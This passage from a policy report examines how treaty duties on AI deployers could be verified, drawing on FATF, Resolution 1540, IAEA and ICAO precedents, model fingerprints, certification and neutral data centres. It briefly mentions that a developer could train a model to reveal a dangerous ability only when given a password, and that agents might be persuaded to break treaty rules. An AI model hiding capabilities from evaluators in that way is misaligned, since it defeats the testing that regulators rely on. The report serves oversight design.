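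Since October 2024, FATF has generally not prioritized the least developed countries for the reviews that can lead to listing, unless they pose a significant risk. This spares countries that have weak controls but little money to launder. It also makes a least developed country's absence from the grey list weaker evidence of good controls.

### Reports under Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 is the closest of the four to a deployer's duty to prevent misuse. The Security Council adopted it in 2004 to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state, even one with few officials, must pass and enforce suitable laws, secure dangerous materials and control exports.

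By March 2023, 185 of the UN's 193 members (96 per cent) had filed the first report that the Security Council asked for in Resolution 1540, according to the chair of the 1540 Committee. The other eight were more than 18 years late. Only 38 states (20 per cent) had ever submitted a voluntary plan for implementing the resolution.

The 96 per cent figure is weak evidence of compliance. According to the UN 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, states should describe steps they "have taken or intend to take", so a report may contain little more than plans. A state could also have an excellent export law but no border staff who can recognise a controlled chemical.

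For each state, the committee's experts keep a table of the measures that state has adopted, based on its reports and other official information. These tables are more informative than a count of reports, but they mostly record which laws and controls exist on paper. The committee does not treat them as a measure of compliance, and it has no inspectors to check how the controls work. There is therefore no reliable figure for how far states have carried out their duties.

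Weak states can ask for help with drafting laws or training staff, and the UN 1540 Committee (2022) described continued work to build national capacity. But a government has to know what it lacks before it can ask. The next comprehensive review of Resolution 1540 is due before December 2027 (UN, 2022), and reviewers will again have difficulty judging enforcement from documents.

### Lighter nuclear checks for states with little to check

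The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify their nuclear material. Many of these states have only small amounts, for example in hospitals or industrial equipment. Since 1974, they have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed verification procedures. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013), the protocol is meant to reduce the burden on states with little or no nuclear activity while keeping the verification system intact.

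To qualify for this arrangement, a state had to stay below fixed quantities, including one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium, and have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a bomb could require about eight kilograms of plutonium. The arrangement was reasonable because a state well below the limits would need to obtain much more material or build large plants before it became dangerous.

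The IAEA could not check whether a state still qualified for the protocol, because the 1974 text suspended both the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect. A state could also keep the protocol while it built a reactor, as long as it had not yet put nuclear material inside. According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the IAEA's governing board found the protocol too easy to qualify for and thought it suspended too many of the normal rules.

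In September 2005 the board kept the protocols but tightened their terms. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists three changes:

- A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility can no longer have a small quantities protocol.
- A state must report its nuclear material at the start and tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.
- The IAEA may carry out inspections.

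States can still combine their routine reports into one a year, so the new terms add little paperwork. But the board needed each state that had already signed a protocol to agree to the change. The protocols were in force with 76 states at the time, according to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System* (2005).

Twenty years later, some states still had not adopted the revised protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 86 states with the revised text and 13 with the original as of June 2025. Saudi Arabia, which has been building its first research reactor, gave up its original protocol only in 2024.

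The IAEA no longer gives states with the original protocol an annual conclusion on whether their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For 2024 it reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and it says the other 15 all had the original protocol. It lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion about those 15, and did not accuse them of hiding anything. The consequence seems mild, and in June 2026 the EU was still urging the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up (EU, 2026).

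### What carries over to AI

An AI treaty cannot copy the air measurements that exposed CFC-11 emissions, and it could only partly copy trade licences. Customs officers can check a shipment of AI chips, but model weights and chatbot answers cross borders over the internet. Comparing both sides' records of a sale might still be useful, because a foreign provider and a local business each keep accounts, but it would miss people who downloaded a model for free.

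Lighter checks for states with small quantities of a controlled item also depend on inspectors being able to count it. They could work under a training limit, where partners could reasonably ask less of a country with very few AI chips. A duty to prevent all misuse involves nothing similar to count, so partners would have no simple way to decide which weak states to excuse.

The risk of allowing later deadlines depends on the duty. Extra years to set up a reporting office would probably do little harm, but a long exemption from controlling access could be dangerous, because a provider could move to an exempt country and serve customers everywhere from there. The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem with factories, but they could limit how much each country produced during the extra years.

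The lessons about staff and institutions apply even when a treaty doesn't control a physical substance. A fund could pay for AI offices as the Multilateral Fund pays for ozone offices, though the AI offices would need more specialised staff and would have more companies to supervise. Evaluators could visit a country and examine real cases, as FATF's do, instead of accepting its laws as evidence. Experience with Resolution 1540 suggests that without such visits, a treaty body could collect reports from almost every member and still not know what had changed.

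The small quantities protocols show the value of keeping a right to inspect even where inspectors rarely use it. If a treaty waives that right at the start, restoring it may take decades. The protocols also show that verifiers can report "no conclusion" rather than treat a lack of evidence as compliance or cheating. That would be a fair description of many countries' compliance with a duty to prevent AI misuse, but if it applied to most members, it would carry little stigma and provide little reassurance.

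Copying FATF's use of pressure through private companies would be risky. AI providers might withdraw from publicly listed countries, as banks do. Users there would lose the service, and some would switch to open-weight models, which are even harder to monitor.

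## Ways to write deployer duties so that they can be checked

Many countries could avoid a verdict of "no conclusion" if negotiators changed what a duty requires and who must produce the evidence. Suppose a country has no frontier developer, and its AI regulator has only six staff. Its health ministry gives nurses in 2,000 clinics an assistant that answers questions about symptoms and doses. The assistant handles 300,000 sessions a month and uses a foreign company's model, which runs on a cloud company's servers in a third country. The country has joined a treaty and promised to prevent misuse, control access and report incidents.

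### Narrow duties and model fingerprints

Negotiators could replace each broad duty with something the regulator can look up:

| Broad duty | Narrower version | What the regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Run only models on a list of tested versions, behind a named filter | The model's fingerprint and the filter's version |
| Control access | Give accounts only to registered clinics, and close them within a day when staff leave | Account lists and staff records |
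| Report incidents | Search the logs every month, and report any break-in within 72 hours of finding it | Search results and the dates of internal messages |

Harack and colleagues describe how a rule about tested versions could work. A laboratory tests a model and records its fingerprint, a hash of the weights. When a data centre runs a model, its hardware computes the fingerprint again, and the verifier compares the two. The small regulator only has to look up the fingerprint in a shared register, not test the model itself. More speculatively, Harack and colleagues suggest that web browsers could check a certificate for each AI tool, much as they already check websites' security certificates. A nurse's browser could then warn her about an unlisted model without any action by the regulator.

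Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the ministry would be using an unlisted model if it fine-tuned the model on medical terms in a local language or compressed it to run on cheaper chips. A developer would also be using an unlisted model after repairing a fault. Laboratories could approve modified versions after a shorter test, but a regulator with six staff would need someone else to do the testing.

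A matching fingerprint also proves only that the data centre is running the model that the laboratory tested. Harack and colleagues treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often discover new abilities for months after its release. A dishonest developer might train a model to reveal a dangerous ability only when given a password. The list would need to cover filters too, because products with identical weights can have very different safeguards, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos do.

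A country can follow every narrow duty and still have misuse, so critics could object that narrow duties give up on the real aim. But a broad duty that nobody can check does not prevent misuse either. If a harmful session gets past the required filter, that is a reason to improve the filter under a narrow duty, but a reason to accuse the country using it under a broad one.

### Evidence from providers and cloud companies

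The ministry's country cannot check even the narrow duties alone, because foreign companies hold some of the records. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries license data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 AI chips. Licensed operators would have to track and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes, and could lose their licences if they failed to do so.

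These licences would come from the country with authority over the data centre. To help the ministry's regulator, a treaty would have to add a duty to share evidence with the country where the customer uses the model. It could set different terms for different records:

- The provider and the cloud company send the regulator monthly totals, model fingerprints and filter versions.
- The provider sends warnings about abuse within a few days.
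- The companies release conversations only in response to a specific legal request.

The last restriction would protect users and fit more easily with the American law on disclosing communications. The treaty would also have to make companies keep records for longer than the gap between the regulator's reviews.

Even officials who know little about AI could use the monthly totals. Suppose the ministry and the provider each report 300,000 sessions, but the cloud company counts 330,000. The difference could come from repeated requests after a bad connection, or from accounts left out of the log. The regulator can ask about it without reading any conversations. Ozone officials similarly compare an exporter's figures with an importer's.

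The companies have a conflict of interest, because a provider that reports a failed filter risks losing its customer and being fined by the regulator. A treaty could penalise hiding a failure more heavily than the failure itself, and signed statements from the hardware would make some false reports harder to produce. Comparing totals helps less if the same company built the model and runs the data centre, because both figures then come from one source. In that case, the provider's home country would have to audit the provider.

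A provider might also stop serving a small country to avoid the paperwork. A standard report for every member would reduce the work of including one more country, and the provider's home government could make such reports a condition of selling access abroad. Either way, the ministry's regulator would depend on cooperation from the governments of the largest developer states, mainly the United States and China.

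At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, frontier companies and Indian developers made a voluntary commitment to improve public understanding of how people use AI, according to the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The companies are supposed to report their progress through a voluntary framework. These reports may help a government plan its policies, but a regulator could not use them to check a particular ministry's service.

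### Certifying national regulators

Even with good evidence, the regulator would have to convince other governments that it acts on that evidence. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms. Its auditors would judge whether a country's rules meet an international standard and whether its regulator enforces them. They would not normally inspect the health ministry themselves.

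Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification. They expect the countries being checked to prefer it, because their own regulators can keep secrets from foreigners. The countries doing the checking are likely to prefer direct inspection, which gives them more reliable information.

Aviation has used a similar system for 25 years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators with a standard set of questions. If a country cannot provide enough evidence that it complies, ICAO records a deficiency and lowers the country's score. A country can show remotely that it has corrected a law or written procedure, but ICAO generally checks changes in practice on site.

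ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives these average scores for audits between 2022 and 2024:

| What ICAO assessed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Overall | 68.7% |
| Having qualified technical staff | 63.2% |
| Continuing to supervise licensed firms and people | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57.1% |
| Investigating accidents and incidents | 56.1% |

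Deployer duties would rely on the same four abilities. Aviation regulators have had decades to develop them, and a plane crash is much harder to overlook than a harmful chatbot conversation, so AI regulators would probably score worse at first. Countries also had ten ICAO activities postponed while the agency completed almost 100, so an AI auditor should expect delays too.

Trager and colleagues argue that certification can work. They note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. Better aircraft must explain part of this improvement. They also report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

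Trager and colleagues would use trade to enforce the system. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Certification could also require a country to impose these restrictions, so that its government would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues warn that this stricter version might unravel if a large market left.

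The import ban would put little pressure on the country in the example because its clinics export nothing. Under one version of the rule, compliance depends on where a company trained the AI, so a local exporter could comply by using a model from a certified country. Losing access to foreign chips or models would hurt the country much more, but the clinics' patients would be among the first to suffer.

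Helping a willing but weak regulator may work better than excluding it. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. A country that refuses to regulate at all would presumably need a stronger incentive.

Certification would also leave a large gap. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need different rules. A certificate would therefore provide little reassurance about a government's own hackers.

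### Who would check the health ministry's records

Under an evidence-sharing duty, the ministry's regulator would check most of the records itself. Certification would add auditors who check the regulator:

| Record | Holder | Check with shared evidence | Check by certification auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint and filter version | Provider and cloud company | The regulator compares both companies' statements with the list of tested versions | Whether the regulator makes the comparison and follows up mismatches |
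| Accounts | Ministry | The regulator compares them with the official register of clinics | Whether the regulator can explain a sample of its decisions |
| Conversations | Ministry, in its cloud database | The regulator tests a random sample inside the ministry | Whether the regulator took a proper sample, without access to the conversations |
| Abuse warnings | Provider | The regulator receives them; the provider's home regulator looks for omissions | Whether the home regulator really audits the provider |
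| Incident reports | Ministry and provider | The regulator compares the two sets | Whether the regulator had good reasons for the cases it closed |

The regulator could do much of this work with six people. If the filter failed to run on one session in a hundred, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such session. Reading all 300 at five minutes each would take 25 hours. A program could check whether the filter ran and leave only the doubtful sessions for a person to read, with patients' names removed.

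Suppose someone steals a nurse's password and asks the assistant how to make a toxin. The provider blocks the request and warns the regulator, the regulator calls the ministry, and the ministry closes the account. Sharing evidence has helped stop the misuse within days. Certification auditors might not see the case file until a year or two later. That would be too late to do anything about the theft, but they could still check that the regulator had responded properly and had not covered up the case.

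The auditors would be especially useful here because the regulator and the ministry belong to the same government. A health minister may well be able to overrule a regulator with six staff, or cut its budget. Other countries would have reason to doubt a favourable report unless someone outside that government had examined how the regulator reached its findings.

The table also shows that the auditors would have to certify both the ministry's country and the provider's home country. Without the second certification, the ministry's regulator would have no way to find out whether the provider is withholding warnings.

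### A model on the ministry's own server

The ministry could end much of its dependence on foreign companies by downloading an open-weight model and running it on eight chips in its own building. This would also keep patients' questions inside the country. But the regulator would lose the provider's warnings and the cloud company's session count, and the server would be far too small to need a licence under a threshold of 1,000 chips.

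The regulator would still know where the server was. It could visit, compute the model's fingerprint and compare it with the published version. It could also require the ministry to keep logs. However, the ministry would control every record and could change the model after the visit. Certification auditors could check that the regulator made such visits, including some without notice.

A treaty could extend this approach to hospitals, banks and other organisations that a country already licenses. The approach would not cover someone who runs a model at home, so a fair treaty would not count one such case as proof that the country had failed in its duties.

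### Neutral data centres

Some governments will not trust each other's equipment or let a foreign inspector near sensitive records. For such cases, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a third country that both sides verify and guard. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the centre's memory if it feared an attack.

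The ministry could use such a centre only for checks. It would send in encrypted conversations, and a treaty partner would send in a testing program. Both sides would inspect the program before it ran and would learn only whether the conversations complied. Harack and colleagues think such confidential checks could let a country with few resources demonstrate compliance without adding infrastructure. The checks could also let a regulator show its citizens that it cannot read their private data.

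If the program could not decide a case, a human assessor could look at the conversation and report a single yes or no. The assessor might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for several years. Microsoft and Huawei have set some precedent for controlled access by letting governments examine source code at secure sites.

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but the main difficulty is security, and they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution. A dishonest verifier could also design a test to extract secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognises a particular type of camouflage. In the ministry's case, a yes-or-no test might reveal that an epidemic had begun.

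Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral experts could examine the tests, or the parties could compare the results with those of publicly available programs. The ministry's regulator would need such help because its six staff could hardly review both the code and the hardware. Even a perfectly secure centre could test only the conversations the ministry sent.

The ministry could instead run the whole assistant at the neutral centre, where a verifier could check each session without moving the records. Harack and colleagues see an advantage in a major power putting computing capacity there, because it would then have more to lose by leaving the agreement. But for the ministry, a diplomatic dispute could mean that nurses lose their assistant. Having centres in several countries would reduce the risk of one host threatening to close the service. Still, a ministry would probably do better to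 use neutral centres for occasional checks.

### Shared inspectors and later starting dates

Small countries could do many of these tasks together. Suppose ten countries each need tests of the same 20 models, at $45,000 per test. Testing separately would cost them $9 million in total, while a shared laboratory could do the work for $900,000. It could also employ specialists whom no member could afford alone, and test the models in languages that foreign laboratories neglect.

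Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would monitor firms for any country that asked. It would do the technical work, and the country would keep the power to impose penalties. The country would save the cost of building its own monitoring agency, keeping up with new standards and protecting sensitive data from hackers.

Outside inspectors may also be more credible. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who pointed out that a notice saying a building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible than one from an independent inspector. The same applies to a government that vouches for its own health ministry.

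Shared inspectors could, however, learn the secrets of several countries and their companies. Trager and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, strict limits on who sees sensitive material, and penalties for leaks, as at the IAEA. They doubt these measures would satisfy the countries with the most advanced developers, and expect those countries to keep regulating their own firms. Countries that mainly use foreign models have fewer technical secrets to lose but would still have to protect citizens' records. Inspectors could do most of the work on the ministry's premises and take away only their findings.

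A treaty could also postpone the harder duties until a country has the money and staff to carry them out. This would be fairer than setting a date that everyone knows some countries will miss. But a government might then avoid building capacity, and rich countries might avoid paying for it, and the duties might never start. To prevent this, outside evaluators could decide when a country is ready, and the treaty could set a final deadline. Donors could extend that deadline only by admitting that they had not provided the money they promised. Simple duties, such as naming an office to receive warnings, could begin at once.

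The UN Secretary-General has called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which does not yet exist. According to the South Centre, it would pay for digital skills, data, affordable computing and support for AI development in poorer countries, a list that does not include inspectors. If 5 per cent of the fund, or $150 million, went to oversight, 100 countries would get $1.5 million each, less than the roughly $2 million India initially allocated to trust and safety. Ten regional centres would instead get $15 million each, which could support a serious laboratory for at least a few years.

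Other governments could check a shared centre more easily than they could check every company in its region. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because international institutions usually give their members enough information to see how the money is spent. This information would confirm that the centre's inspectors existed and were working, but not that they had found every violation.

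### AI agents that follow treaties

A more speculative option is to build compliance into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their users unless an instruction would break a particular treaty. For example, the health ministry's agent could refuse to give an account to someone outside the registered clinics. If such agents were reliable, other countries would not need to monitor every instruction a government gave its agents.

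*Treaty-Following AI* says its proposal depends on solving several technical and legal problems. The agent would have to interpret the treaty correctly in situations the negotiators had not foreseen, and governments would have to settle who was responsible for its mistakes. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy, not those that private companies or individuals deploy, so it would not cover much of what deployer duties are meant to prevent.

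Some developers already try to teach models legal rules. Scale AI, an American company, has marketed a military model called Defense Llama as trained on data that includes the laws of war. But training a model on a rule does not guarantee that it will follow the rule, and a government could replace a model that refused its orders. A treaty partner would therefore need proof of which model was running, and would need to test whether that model kept refusing when a user tried to persuade it to break the rules.
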